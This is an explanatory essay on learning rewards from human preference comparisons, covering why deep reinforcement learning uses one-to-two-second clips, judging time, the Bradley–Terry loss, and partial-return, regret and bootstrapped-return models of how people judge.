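Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, went back to judgments of whole runs and left it to the program to divide up the credit. They treat a trajectory as a bag and its steps as the items. All the steps contribute to the total, so no single one decides it, but the value of a step can depend on what happened before. The return is

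G = Σ R(s, a, h)

where h is a hidden state that the program updates at every step. It may stand for something in the environment that the agent's state description omits, or for something in the person watching, such as her mood.

In one of their tasks, an agent earns a reward for each step it spends in a treasure zone, but only if it has already picked up a key elsewhere. The state contains only the agent's position, so a step in the treasure zone looks the same with or without the key, and the reward therefore lacks the Markov property. Early and colleagues used a neural network with a running memory, which could learn from the totals alone that an earlier visit to the key made the treasure valuable.

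On this task, the mean squared error in predicting a run's return was 7.76 for a network without memory and 0.39 for the researchers' preferred design. Across five such tasks, agents trained on that design's rewards and given its hidden state came close to agents that had the true reward and hidden state, and outperformed them on two. The method also tolerated wrong labels. The researchers usually had to swap at least 30% of the labels between runs before the network with memory did as badly as the one without memory did on clean data.

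These results depend on much richer feedback than a comparison provides. A program labeled each run with its exact return, and Early and colleagues acknowledge that people find it easier to rank two runs than to give such a number. They left rankings and human judges to future work. The method also used far more data than an expert could reasonably have supplied to the early preference-based methods. Even for their first tests, on toy problems, Early and colleagues generated 5,000 labeled sequences per problem.

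## Why deep reinforcement learning switched to clips of one to two seconds

Christiano and colleagues trained each of their Atari agents for 50 million time steps. At 15 steps per second, a person would need more than 900 hours to watch one agent's training. Deep reinforcement learning generates far more behavior than anyone can judge, so the researchers had to choose what to show. They asked people to compare hundreds or thousands of pairs of clips, each lasting one to two seconds.

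### Three processes running at once

The 2017 system trains two neural networks together. One is the policy. The other is a reward model, which predicts a reward for each step from the agent's observations and actions. Three processes run in parallel:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the predicted reward.
2. A program cuts pairs of clips from the agent's behavior and sends them to a person, who picks the better clip, calls a tie or says that she can't tell.
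3. A training program adjusts the reward model to fit the answers.

The agent keeps training while a person compares two clips, and the predicted reward changes as new answers come in. Christiano and colleagues therefore used policy gradient methods, which other researchers had already applied successfully to changing rewards.

The robot clips lasted 1.5 seconds, which was between 15 and 60 steps depending on the task. The Atari clips lasted 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds. People answered 700 questions for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. The first questions, a quarter of the total for the robots, showed clips of an untrained policy. Questions then became less frequent as training went on. For Atari, the reward model learned only from the latest 3,000 answers, so that it reflected the agent's current behavior.

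The researchers also removed clues to the goal. Normally an episode ends when a robot falls over, and an agent can learn from this alone that falling matters, so the researchers removed such endings. They also blacked out the score in the Atari games.

Most of the judges were contractors with no knowledge of the algorithm. They took 3 to 5 seconds per answer on average, and the researchers estimated the total judging time at between 30 minutes and 5 hours per task. Giving 5,500 answers would take 4.6 hours at 3 seconds each and 7.6 hours at 5 seconds, so the people judging the games must have averaged close to 3 seconds.

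Even 5,500 answers covered only about 0.55% of an Atari agent's play, because each pair of clips contains 50 steps, for a total of 275,000. This agrees with the "less than 1%" in the preprint. In the published abstract, Christiano and colleagues give a figure of about 0.1%, which is too low for these runs if every step of a clip counts.

### What the agents learned

On the eight simulated robot tasks, which included running, hopping and balancing, 700 answers were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, depending on the task.

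With 1,400 simulated answers, the agents did slightly better than agents that had the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward gave better guidance because it also credited behavior that usually comes just before a high reward. One conference reviewer found this unsatisfying and thought agents trained on simulated answers should do strictly worse, since the answers contain nothing that isn't already in the true reward. The reviewer's conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a reward can be easier to learn from without containing more information. But Christiano and colleagues did not test their explanation.

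People did clearly better than the simulated expert on one task, Ant, in which a four-legged robot has to run. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright. The standard reward also includes a bonus for standing upright, but that bonus was less useful. This result is therefore evidence that people can supply a better goal than a hand-written formula, but it is little help in deciding how long the clips should be.

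The seven Atari games were harder. With 3,300 simulated answers, the agents matched or came close to the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. They approached it more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and on Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a lot but never matched it. A set of human answers was often about as useful as a set of simulated answers 40% smaller.

In Enduro, a racing game, the agent has to overtake other cars. An agent that moves at random rarely does this, so it rarely earns a reward, and simulated answers didn't help much. People tended to favor any progress toward overtaking, and agents trained on their answers beat the researchers' baseline algorithm.

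The clearest failure was Qbert, in which the player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their color. The agent trained on human answers never learned to beat the first level. Christiano and colleagues thought this might be because short clips of Qbert are confusing and hard to evaluate. The agent trained on the simulated expert's answers, which were based on clips of the same length, eventually came close to normal performance. The clips therefore contained enough information for a judge who knew the reward of every step, but people probably had trouble interpreting them. Longer clips might have helped, but the researchers did not report trying any.

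The results with human feedback come from a single run per task, while those with simulated feedback are averages over three or five runs. Chance could therefore explain a failure like the one on Qbert or a success like the one on Enduro.

The researchers also taught three behaviors that had no reward function, giving the feedback themselves. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 answers in less than an hour. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800 answers, and an Enduro agent learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300. A person can see at least part of each behavior in a second or two, so they are good candidates for short clips.

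### The argument for short clips

Christiano and colleagues did not set out the case for short clips in one place, but their remarks add up to an argument with five premises:

1. A neural network needs many answers to learn a reward.
2. Human time is scarce compared with the agent's time.
3. Judging even the shortest clip takes a few seconds, and beyond a certain length the time grows in proportion.
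4. An answer about a clip teaches the reward model more than an answer about a single frame.
5. People's verdicts on clips carry over to the behavior as a whole.

Training required many answers because the reward model was a general-purpose network. For the robots, it had two layers of 64 units, with 4,096 connections between them. The pole-balancing program of 2014 had only nine weights to learn and needed about two answers. A simpler formula would have worked for the robots, but nobody had one for Atari images.

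How scarce human time is depends on who gives the feedback. Contractors were cheap enough that the researchers saw diminishing returns in further reducing the number of answers. An expert's time is harder to get, and so is the time of a particular person whose tastes the agent is supposed to learn.

The researchers based their premise about judging time on experience with their raters and published no timings for clips of different lengths. Two recent papers offer indirect evidence. For *RoboGaze* (2026), annotators marked and described events in robot videos, and a minute-long clip took them five to six times as long as a ten-second one. If each clip took a fixed amount of time plus an amount proportional to its length, the fixed part was at most the time needed to annotate 2.5 seconds of footage. But these annotators watched each clip several times to mark events to a tenth of a second,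 which is much slower work than picking the better of two clips.

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), people compared two robot videos on several criteria of their own choosing. Each judgment took about half as long as a single overall verdict, because they had to watch the videos only once for all the criteria. Watching must therefore have taken much of the time needed for an overall verdict. This is a reason to shorten the videos, but asking more questions about each one also saves time per judgment.

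### How much human time did clips save?

Christiano and colleagues said they gathered about 100 times as many comparisons as Akrour's group had in 2012 and 2014, while using less than 10 times as much human time.

The first half of this claim is about right. APRIL needed about 15 comparisons, and the tasks in the 2014 paper took between 2 and 30. 700 answers is about 47 times APRIL's number, and 5,500 is about 367 times.

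The second half of the claim is hard to check because programs gave nearly all the earlier answers, so we can only estimate how long a person would have needed. The robot clips of 2017 ran at 10 to 40 steps per second. At those speeds, one of APRIL's 1,000-step mountain car runs would last 25 to 100 seconds, and a person would need 7 to 27 minutes to watch the 16 runs behind 15 comparisons. Answering 700 questions about clips takes 35 to 58 minutes, or 1.3 to 9 times as long, which fits the claim. The five hours for an Atari game are 11 to 45 times as long, which does not fit the claim. Mountain car runs also end as soon as the car reaches the hilltop, so the true figure for APRIL would be lower and the ratios higher.

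The closest thing to a measurement of teaching time comes from an experiment with the Nao robot. Akrour and colleagues wrote that it confirmed the feasibility of teaching the robot simple behaviors "in a matter of minutes," with demonstrations only ten actions long. The simulated robots of 2017 took roughly ten times as long to teach, though they learned much harder behaviors.

A better argument for clips is that they save the judge time, and it doesn't depend on the earlier experiments. If the reward model needs 5,500 answers, and each answer required watching one new run of 1,000 steps at the same speeds as before, the judge would spend between 38 and 153 hours on a single game, whereas with clips it took about five hours.

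*Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) says that the approach "drastically reduces human effort," since people needed to give feedback on as little as 1% of the agent's actions. This is true compared with judging every action, but it doesn't show an advantage of clips over whole runs, because 15 complete runs would also be a tiny fraction of what a deep reinforcement learning agent does.

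### Choosing the length of a clip

Christiano and colleagues reported that people needed a while just to understand what was happening in a very short clip, while for longer clips the time to judge grew roughly linearly with length. They tried to use the shortest clips for which this linear relationship held. They also found that longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame.

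A toy model with invented numbers shows why this rule makes sense. Suppose that judging a pair of clips, each k seconds long, takes 2k seconds or 3 seconds, whichever is longer, and that the answer provides √k units of information. Making the clips four times as long then doubles the information per answer but halves the information per second of footage.

| Clip length (seconds) | Judging time (seconds) | Information per answer | Information per minute of judging |
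|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.32 | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.71 | 14.1 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1.22 | 24.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.73 | 17.3 |
| 6 | 12 | 2.45 | 12.2 |
| 60 | 120 | 7.75 | 3.9 |

Lengthening a clip up to 1.5 seconds gives more information without adding to the judging time. Beyond that, judging time grows faster than the information. The best length is therefore 1.5 seconds, where judging time starts to grow, which is also the length given by the researchers' rule.

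The model is sensitive to its assumptions. If information grew in direct proportion to length, every clip of 1.5 seconds or more would be equally good, so there would be no reason to avoid whole runs. If the judge always needed 3 seconds to orient herself and then another 2k to watch and decide, the best length would still be 1.5 seconds, but a three-second clip would lose only about 6% of the information per minute, compared with 29% in the table. And if the behavior takes five seconds to appear, a 1.5-second clip may provide no information.

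*Beyond Labels* (2026) applies the same principle to questions about images. Its program uses measured response times to estimate how many seconds a person will take to answer each type of question, then selects the question that gives the most information per second. Nobody seems to have chosen the length of video clips this way.

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, derived a best length from a different trade-off. They assume that the judge adds up the rewards in a segment of L steps and then guesses how well the agent will do afterward, with an error of at most ν. If she can watch N steps in total, the error in estimating how good a policy is will, with probability 1 − δ, be no more than

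(1 / (1 − γ)) · √(L · ln(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) · ν

The first term grows with L because longer segments are fewer in number, which increases sampling error. The second term shrinks because the judge's guess is about a more distant future, which discounting makes less important. With γ = 0.99, 87% of the judge's error remains after a 15-step segment and 55% after a 60-step segment.

Even with no fixed overhead per question, the formula rules out very short segments. It also implies that the best length depends on how much the judge can watch. Assmus and colleagues confirmed this on a simulated running robot, trying lengths from 5 to 40 steps with six viewing budgets. The best segments were longer when the budget was larger. If this holds for people, a length that suits 700 answers may be too short for 5,500.

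### Telling free space from a wall

Short clips can also help with credit assignment. In the earlier example, a robot spends its time in free space, against a wall or at its goal. The owner's preference between two whole runs left free space and the wall with the same weight.

Now suppose a program cuts two clips from the run she rejected, one of the robot rolling through free space and one of it scraping along the wall. If she prefers the first, the smallest weights that fit both of her answers are about −0.33 for free space, −1.33 for the wall and 1.67 for the goal. This comparison of clips distinguishes free space from the wall, which the comparison of whole runs did not.

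A well-chosen pair of whole runs could do the same, but pairs of clips can be useful even when chosen at random. The rejected run was 70% free space and 30% wall. If each clip shows only one of the two, a random pair from that run will include one of each 42% of the time.

Short clips also let the owner give more answers in the same time. In the toy model, comparing a pair of one-minute runs takes two minutes, which is enough time to compare 40 pairs of 1.5-second clips. The single comparison yields at most one bit of information, while the 40 comparisons yield at most 40 bits. This only helps if the owner's dislike of wall contact in a clip reflects what she wants from the whole run. If following the wall is the quickest way to the goal, her answer will mislead the program.

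### Clips against single frames

Christiano and colleagues tested part of this argument on the robot tasks by replacing the clips with segments one step long and keeping everything else the same, including the number of comparisons. The agents did much worse, and the researchers concluded that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. They could not run this test on Atari because the reward model there takes four successive images as input.

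A simulated expert gave the 700 answers in each of these runs. It had access to the exact reward for every step, so it could judge a frame as easily as a clip. The experiment shows that an answer about a clip improves the reward model more than an answer about a frame, even when both are equally easy to judge. The advantage may be larger with human judges, since nobody can tell from a still image how fast a robot is moving. But the experiment didn't measure the advantage with human judges, or how much time they would have saved by looking at frames. The researchers said only that comparing clips was nearly as fast as comparing frames.

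In later simulations, each answer was usually more informative when segments were longer, though the size of the effect varied. In *LEMUR*, with 300 questions per simulated teacher, segments of 50 steps did better than segments of 35 or 1, but the method still worked with the shorter ones. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compared lengths from 1 to 20 steps. Longer segments helped a great deal in one experiment, a little in others and not at all in another.

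Segment length can also matter after the person has answered. The method in *PAWS* (2026) learns from 500 comparisons of 64-step segments how good a stretch of behavior is, then uses this to improve the policy. When it used pieces of 32, 16 and 8 steps to improve the policy, the success rate fell each time, although the comparisons were the same. The 2017 system splits each verdict further, into rewards for single steps.

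### Clips against whole runs

Christiano and colleagues did not report comparing clips with whole episodes. Their experiment supports using more than one frame, but it does not show that 1.5-second clips work better than 15-second clips or complete runs. Later work addresses that question, but only in theory or with feedback generated by programs.

Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, studied what happens when an episode of H steps is cut into m equal segments and a judge gives each one a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They proved an upper limit on how much return the agent loses while it is learning. The limit contains the factor

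exp(H · r / 2m)

where r is the largest possible reward for a step. For 100 steps with rewards of at most 0.1, the factor is 148 if the judge rates the whole episode, 2.7 with five segments and 1.6 with ten. Du and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can avoid an exponential factor of almost this size.

Deep reinforcement learning switched to short clips because the chance that a judge gives a thumbs-up gets close to 0% or 100% on long runs. In one model, a run with a return of 10 gets a thumbs-up 99.995% of the time, and a run with a return of 8 gets one 99.97% of the time. The learner would need thousands of answers to detect the difference. If both runs are cut into ten equal pieces, the chances are 73% and 69% for each piece. Cutting up the episode makes little difference when the judge instead reports the total reward of each segment.

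This argument for short segments is good when feedback is a yes or no, but weaker for comparisons, where only the difference in value between the two runs matters. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge would prefer the run worth 10 to the run worth 8 about 88% of the time, so her answer is still quite informative. Her answers become predictable only when the runs are far apart in value. Splitting an episode into ten segments also requires ten answers from the judge, which is extra work that the theory leaves out.

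Assmus and colleagues compared their segment method with three algorithms that use whole trajectories, keeping the total number of steps shown to the judge roughly equal. On three simulated robots, at least one of the segment lengths they tried beat all three algorithms when the runs were longest. But the algorithms differed in more than the length of what they showed. The simulated judge also scored each segment using the rewards the agent collected after the segment ended, which gave it an advantage over a person watching a clip, who can only guess at those rewards.

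In one recent experiment, however, labels for whole runs worked better than labels for segments. In *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling* (2026), a robot policy learns from runs with quality labels and is then asked to produce behavior of the best quality. On one manipulation task, the policy succeeded 84.3% of the time with a single label for each whole run, 48.0% with a label for each segment, and 71.0% with both. To make the segment grades fair, the researchers compared each segment only with others from the same part of a run, but the policy could still raise its score on individual segments without getting any closer to finishing the task.

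The result doesn't refute the 2017 method, because it used graded labels rather than people's comparisons. But it gives some reason to doubt the premise that judging short stretches of behavior is enough to produce good behavior overall. That premise was safest for the 2017 robot tasks, where the true reward for a step depended on things like the robot's speed and position at that moment.

Short clips still remained in use. In the human experiments for *STAIR* (2025), the researchers compared clips about one second long to judge which did better at a task.

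### Are 500 answers too many?

Akrour's earlier methods needed a few dozen answers at most. In the slides *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, Akrour (2024) called the 500 or more answers that deep methods require unrealistic, and orders of magnitude more than the older methods needed when they designed their own questions. Akrour also listed several concessions that Christiano and colleagues made to use deep networks, including taking clips from recorded behavior instead of generating the most useful behavior to show.

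Akrour also objected that several contractors had shared the work. Sharing it does no harm in Pong, where everyone agrees on what winning means, but it defeats the purpose if the agent is meant to learn what one person wants. In Akrour's own project, a program decides when to plant crops and how much to water and fertilize them, and farmers may weigh the results differently.

The comparison with older methods is not entirely fair, because their low numbers came from simulated users on small problems. Akrour concedes that most research in the field has used simulated users and that little is known about how well they match real ones. Akrour also explains the Qbert failure differently from Christiano and colleagues, attributing it to the game being too abstract. If Akrour is right, longer clips would not have helped much.

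Five hundred answers at 3 to 5 seconds each also take only 25 to 42 minutes, which one person could manage in a sitting. The objection is much stronger for tasks like farming, where two seconds of behavior mean nothing and the farmer has to consider a whole season. If each comparison took two minutes, 500 of them would take almost 17 hours.

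## What a clip comparison assumes about the person judging

The 2017 system has to turn one answer about two clips into rewards for as many as 120 steps, so it needs a formula that connects those rewards to the person's choice. Christiano and colleagues used a formula that depends on several assumptions about how the person judges. Some of these assumptions held partly because the researchers told their judges to behave that way.

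### The formula

The system adds up the reward model's predictions for all the steps in each clip. If S1 and S2 are the totals for the two clips, then

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(S1) / (exp(S1) + exp(S2))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(S1) turns this into 1 / (1 + exp(S2 − S1)), which is the Bradley–Terry model with a clip's partial return as its utility.

The training program adjusts the network to minimize the *cross-entropy loss*, which measures how badly the formula predicted the person's answers:

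loss = −Σ [μ1 · ln P(clip 1 preferred) + μ2 · ln P(clip 2 preferred)]

The sum runs over all the comparisons except those the person answered with "can't tell," which the program discards. If she chose clip 1, μ1 is 1 and μ2 is 0. The values are swapped if she chose clip 2, and both are 0.5 for a tie.

Suppose the predicted rewards total 3 for clip 1 and 1 for clip 2, so the formula gives clip 1 a probability of 0.88. The loss is 0.13 if the person chooses clip 1, 1.13 if she calls a tie and 2.13 if she chooses clip 2. If she chooses clip 2, training pushes the predicted reward of every step in clip 1 down and that of every step in clip 2 up. The slope of the loss has the same size, 0.88, for every step, so one answer doesn't distinguish the good steps in a clip from the bad ones. The network learns the difference through other comparisons, because similar steps appear in other clips and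 it tends to give them similar rewards.

People also make careless mistakes, and the plain formula leaves almost no room for them. If one clip's total is 10 higher, the formula gives the opposite answer a chance of about 1 in 22,000, so a single slip produces a loss of 10 and can distort the rewards. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random:

P′ = 0.9 · P + 0.05

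The prediction now stays between 5% and 95%, so no answer can add more than about 3 to the loss. The reason given was that people keep making some errors even when one clip is far better. In Akrour's 2014 model, by contrast, a user never errs once the difference is large enough.

The basic formula is still standard. *PrefO2O* (2026), a method for transferring learned preferences, uses the same sums and the same loss.

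### The contractors' instructions

Christiano and colleagues published the instructions they gave their contractors. For both robots and games, contractors had to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and consider only events they saw in the clips. In the games, they were told not to worry about how the agent had got into its situation, so it didn't matter if one agent had more lives or had reached a higher level. They could treat an agent's play as average if it was already dead when the clip began, but a clip that showed it dying was definitely bad.

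The formula counts only the steps within a clip, and a contractor who followed these instructions would do the same. But the researchers also asked contractors to play each game for five minutes first, because it is often hard to tell from short clips what a game is about. Playing also teaches someone what is likely to happen next, and contractors then had to disregard that knowledge when they compared clips.

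Each task came with a one- or two-sentence guide, and some guides nearly stated the hidden reward. The guide for the Cheetah robot, for instance, was that it should move to the right as fast as possible. The experiments therefore show that people can apply such rules to clips, but they are much weaker evidence about how people judge clips without a rule.

### Rewards that add up

Adding up the rewards in a clip assumes that the value of each step doesn't depend on the rest of the clip. Someone who judges a clip only by its best moment breaks this assumption. The contractors' rules are a good test of it because they describe judgments the researchers wanted.

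The rule about dying can be expressed as a sum of rewards, even though dying overrides everything else. The penalty for dying only has to exceed the most the agent could gain in the rest of the clip. If an agent can shoot at most five ships in 25 steps, at one point each, a penalty of 6 is enough. A whole game with hundreds of ships would need a penalty in the hundreds, so the rule is easier to express as a sum when clips are short.

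In the Reacher task, a robot arm has to keep a green dot close to a red one. Contractors had to rate an arm that was near for part of the clip and far for the rest below one that stayed at an intermediate distance throughout. Suppose one arm spends half the clip at 1 centimeter and half at 9, while the other stays at 5. If the penalty for each step equals the distance, both arms average 5 and the clips tie. If the penalty is the distance squared, the steady arm averages 25 and the other averages 41, so the steady arm rates higher. The contractors' rule is therefore consistent with adding up a penalty for each step, if the penalty grows faster than the distance.

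The researchers may not have used this reward to score the agent. They describe the true rewards in the robot tasks as linear in distances, positions and velocities. With a penalty proportional to distance, the simulated expert would have called the two arms equal. The human results don't show how contractors interpreted the rule, because one of the researchers gave the Reacher feedback to save time.

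The rule for Hopper, a one-legged robot, is harder to fit. The first priority was for the robot's center to move to the right. If two robots were roughly tied, the one whose center was higher won. Suppose "roughly tied" means within 10 centimeters:

| Clip | Distance moved to the right | Height of the center |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 cm | 110 cm |
| B | 28 cm | 105 cm |
| C | 36 cm | 100 cm |

A and B are roughly tied, so A wins on height. B beats C for the same reason. But C moved 16 centimeters farther than A, so C beats A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, whether or not the scores are sums. With only these three answers to learn from, the learner's best fit would give all three clips the same total and each answer a 50% chance. In practice, a large reward for speed and a small one for height would come close to the rule, and most of the errors would involve clips whose difference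 in distance is near the cutoff for a tie.

Adding up rewards also requires knowing their sizes, and a consistent judge may reveal only their order. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* gives an example with a safe action worth 0 and a risky one that is equally likely to lead to a loss of 10 or a win. The risky action is better on average if the win is worth 11, but worse if it is worth 9. In both cases, a judge who compares single steps by their reward and never errs prefers the win to the safe action and the safe action to the loss, so the learner can't determine from her answers whether to take the risk. The Bradley–Terry formula infers the sizes from how often people contradict themselves, which requires their inconsistency to reflect how strong their preferences are. Clips of many steps also help when they mix good and bad events, since the judge then has to weigh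 the good against the bad.

### Timing within a clip

Reordering the steps in a clip does not change the sum of their rewards. Christiano and colleagues say in a footnote that their formula can be read as describing someone who doesn't care when things happen in a clip, and that discounting would also have been reasonable.

In one five-step clip, the robot arm's distance from the target goes 9, 7, 5, 3, 1, and in another it goes 1, 3, 5, 7, 9. Any penalty that depends only on distance gives both clips the same total, so the formula predicts a 50% chance for each. Assmus and colleagues argue that someone judging a goal-reaching task would prefer the agent that is getting closer, even if the average distances are equal. She might just be giving more weight to the end of the clip. If the penalty equals the distance, the last step counts in full, and each earlier step counts 10% less than the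 one after it, the totals are −18.8 for the approaching arm and −22.2 for the other. The formula then predicts that she would choose the approaching arm about 97% of the time.

The network can partly make up for this if its input includes the arm's velocity. It can then give a higher reward to an arm that is 5 centimeters from the target and moving toward it than to one at the same distance and moving away. Its predictions would match the person's choices, but it would have learned to reward approaching the target, when she wanted the arm to be at the target.

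Some researchers now use simulated judges that weight the steps of a segment unequally. In *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026), the ideal judge weights every step equally, while the fallible judge has "myopic" weights and four other flaws, such as making mistakes and skipping questions.

### What came before and what comes next

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* describes two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In the first, the car heads straight for the wall, but the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car starts out about to crash and escapes with a scrape. Only the second clip includes a penalty, so the formula ranks the first clip higher. Most people would probably choose the second, but to do so they have to consider how much danger the car was in at the start and what will happen after the clip ends.

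Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, make a similar point about chess. Suppose someone cares only about winning. The reward is zero until the game ends, so the formula predicts no preference between two clips from the middle of a game. But she will prefer the clip in which her side captures the opponent's queen, because she thinks the capture will help her side win. A learner built on the assumption that she judged only what was in the clip will assign reward to capturing queens for its own sake.

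Marklund and Van Roy propose scoring a clip by its *bootstrapped return*, which is the partial return plus the future return that the person expects from the clip's last state. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) models choices in the same way. The person's expectations can be mistaken. In one of Marklund and Van Roy's examples, an agent in a grid can move toward a treasure on the right or exit on the left. Someone who wrongly believes that the grid wraps around may prefer the exit, thinking it is a shortcut. If the learner fits the rewards and her expectations separately, the learned expectations capture her mistake and the learned reward still favors the treasure.

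Marklund and Van Roy cite the 2017 suggestion that the learned reward included credit for behavior that usually comes before a high reward as evidence that people look ahead. But the agents in question were trained by a simulated expert that judged each clip only by the reward inside it, so a judge looking ahead can't have caused the effect.

The racing game Enduro is better evidence. The guide told contractors to prefer the agent that passed more cars, but they tended to favor any progress toward passing one. They seem to have given credit for a pass they expected after the clip ended. But gaining on another car is visible in the clip too, so they may have thought they were following the instructions.

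### Three steps toward the goal and three steps away

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* offers another way to score a clip. The *regret* of a segment is how much worse the segment leaves the agent than the best possible behavior from the same starting state would have. If chance plays no part,

regret = best return from the start − (partial return + best return from the end)

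The probability that a person prefers clip 1 is then 1 / (1 + exp(regret 1 − regret 2)), so she tends to choose the clip with less regret.

Suppose an agent gets −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. In clip A, it goes from 4 steps from the goal to 1. In clip B, it goes from 7 steps away to 10. Both clips last three steps and have a partial return of −3, so the 2017 formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred.

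The best return from 4 steps away is −4. Clip A takes three steps and ends one step away, for a total of −4, so its regret is 0. The best return from 7 steps away is −7. Clip B takes three steps and ends ten steps away, for a total of −13, so its regret is 6. Each step in the wrong direction adds 2 to the regret, one for the step itself and one for the step needed to undo it. The person therefore chooses clip A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−6)), or about 99.8%.

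A third clip, in which the agent goes from 10 steps away to 7, shows how regret differs from the bootstrapped return. The last column assumes that the person expects the agent to take the shortest route from then on.

| Clip | Steps from the goal | Partial return | Regret | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 to 1 | −3 | 0 | −4 |
| B | 7 to 10 | −3 | 6 | −13 |
| C | 10 to 7 | −3 | 0 | −10 |

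A and C are equally good by regret, because the agent makes no mistakes in either. A person judging by bootstrapped return would choose A over C 99.8% of the time, because the agent in A is nearly at the goal. Regret measures the agent's decisions, while bootstrapped return also counts a good position, even one the agent was lucky enough to start near.

When chance is involved, regret compares each action with the best action available at that moment, using the return the agent could expect from each:

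regret = Σ (V*(s) − Q*(s, a))

V*(s) is the best expected return from state s, and Q*(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a there and acts optimally afterward. Buying a ticket that loses money on average therefore counts as a mistake even if the ticket wins. Someone judging by partial return would prefer the clip with the winning ticket.

The choice between partial return and regret matters much less for whole runs. If chance plays no part and two runs start in the same state and continue to the end of the task, both models give the same prediction. In the corridor example, the straight run has a return of 7 and a regret of 0, and the dithering run has a return of 5 and a regret of 2. Both models predict that the robot's owner will choose the straight run 88% of the time. The predictions can differ when researchers cut the runs into clips that start in different states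 and stop before the task ends.

The regret model also makes a demanding assumption, that the judge can recognize the best possible behavior. Assmus and colleagues object that she may not know it, and their model requires only that she estimate how well the agent she is watching will do from there on. Marklund and Van Roy add that people often want an AI system because it may make better decisions than they can. In their grid example, a learner would infer a large reward on the left if it knew that the grid doesn't wrap around and assumed that the person knew this too.

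### Clips that start in different places

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips that generally began in different states, unlike Wilson's snippets. They acknowledged that this made people's answers harder to interpret, but their method still worked.

The formula puts the rewards for all states on one scale, so it treats a comparison between two unrelated situations the same way as a comparison between two actions in the same situation. This is reasonable for a running robot, because it repeats much the same stride and a contractor can compare its speed in any two clips.

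The assumption is less reasonable for a robot that has to walk to an object, pick it up and carry it back, because a person may have to compare efficient walking with a careful grasp. In *STAIR*, people watched pairs of 20-step clips in which an expert policy opened a window with a robot arm, and chose the clip they thought was more beneficial for the task. They clearly tended to prefer clips from later in the run. Since all the clips came from the same expert, their choices mostly reflected how far the task had progressed and gave little information about which actions were better.

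This preference does not settle which model is right. Regret alone would not explain it, because an expert's clips should all have a regret near zero. The bootstrapped return would explain it, but so would partial return if people attach more reward to the later stages, which is how STAIR interprets it.

Whatever its cause, the preference wastes questions, because an agent still reaching for the window handle can't yet choose to pull it. The STAIR researchers illustrated this with an artificial task of 100 stages, each with five possible actions. Only 1,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs of actions are within the same stage, so a randomly chosen pair has less than a 1% chance of comparing two actions the agent could choose between. In their simulations, comparing actions within a stage made learning more efficient, especially when some stages had much higher rewards than others.

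In real tasks, nobody gives the program a list of stages, so STAIR estimates how easily the agent's current policy gets from one state to another and favors questions about clips that are close together by this measure. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* also raises the concern that clips might come from different stages, and it shows people full trajectories instead.

### A constant that no comparison reveals

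The clips in a comparison normally have the same length. Adding the same number to the reward for every step therefore changes both totals by the same amount. The predicted choice stays the same, so no set of answers is enough to detect the added constant.

In some tasks, adding a constant to every reward reverses the goal. The corridor robot gets −1 for each ordinary step and +10 for reaching the dock, which ends the run. Adding 2 to each reward makes these +1 and +12. Every two-step clip gains 4, so comparisons between these clips don't change. But the straight run is now worth 15 and the dithering run 17, and a robot that rolls back and forth for 100 steps without docking collects 100, so the best policy is never to dock.

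The problem arises only if the agent can affect how long the run lasts. If every run has the same number of steps, the constant changes all the returns by the same amount. Christiano and colleagues removed the endings that could reveal the goal, which also made the unknown constant harmless. Robots that fell over received a penalty and carried on, and the Atari agents got no signal when a life or a game ended. The researchers knew that the answers could not determine the constant, so they shifted the predicted rewards to average zero. If the agent had been able to end the task early, that arbitrary choice might have determined whether it tried to.

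*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* suggests that this weakness may be one reason researchers so often give all runs a fixed length. In its experiments on grid worlds with variable-length runs, the partial return model performed very badly with both human and simulated answers unless the researchers corrected for the constant.

A bias toward ending or prolonging episodes can also look like successful learning. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for reward learning and imitation, includes a pair of tasks that test for this bias. An imitation method biased toward ending episodes succeeded at one task and failed at the other.

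*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes a remedy of adding steps after the end of a run and fixing their reward at zero. Suppose each real step has a reward of −1. In one three-step clip, the agent reaches the goal on the first step, and two added steps follow. In the other clip, it wanders for three steps. The totals are −1 and −3, so a person who judges by partial return would choose the first clip 88% of the time. If the learner wrongly assigned each real step a reward of +1, the totals would be 1 and 3. It would then predict that she chooses the first clip only 12% of the time, so her answers can now correct the error in the reward.

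### Can instructions make people fit the formula?

One defense of the 2017 formula is that it doesn't need to describe how people naturally judge, as long as they can learn to judge the way it assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a delivery game. They taught people how the game awards points, then asked them to compare short paths. They helped some groups judge by partial return and others by regret.

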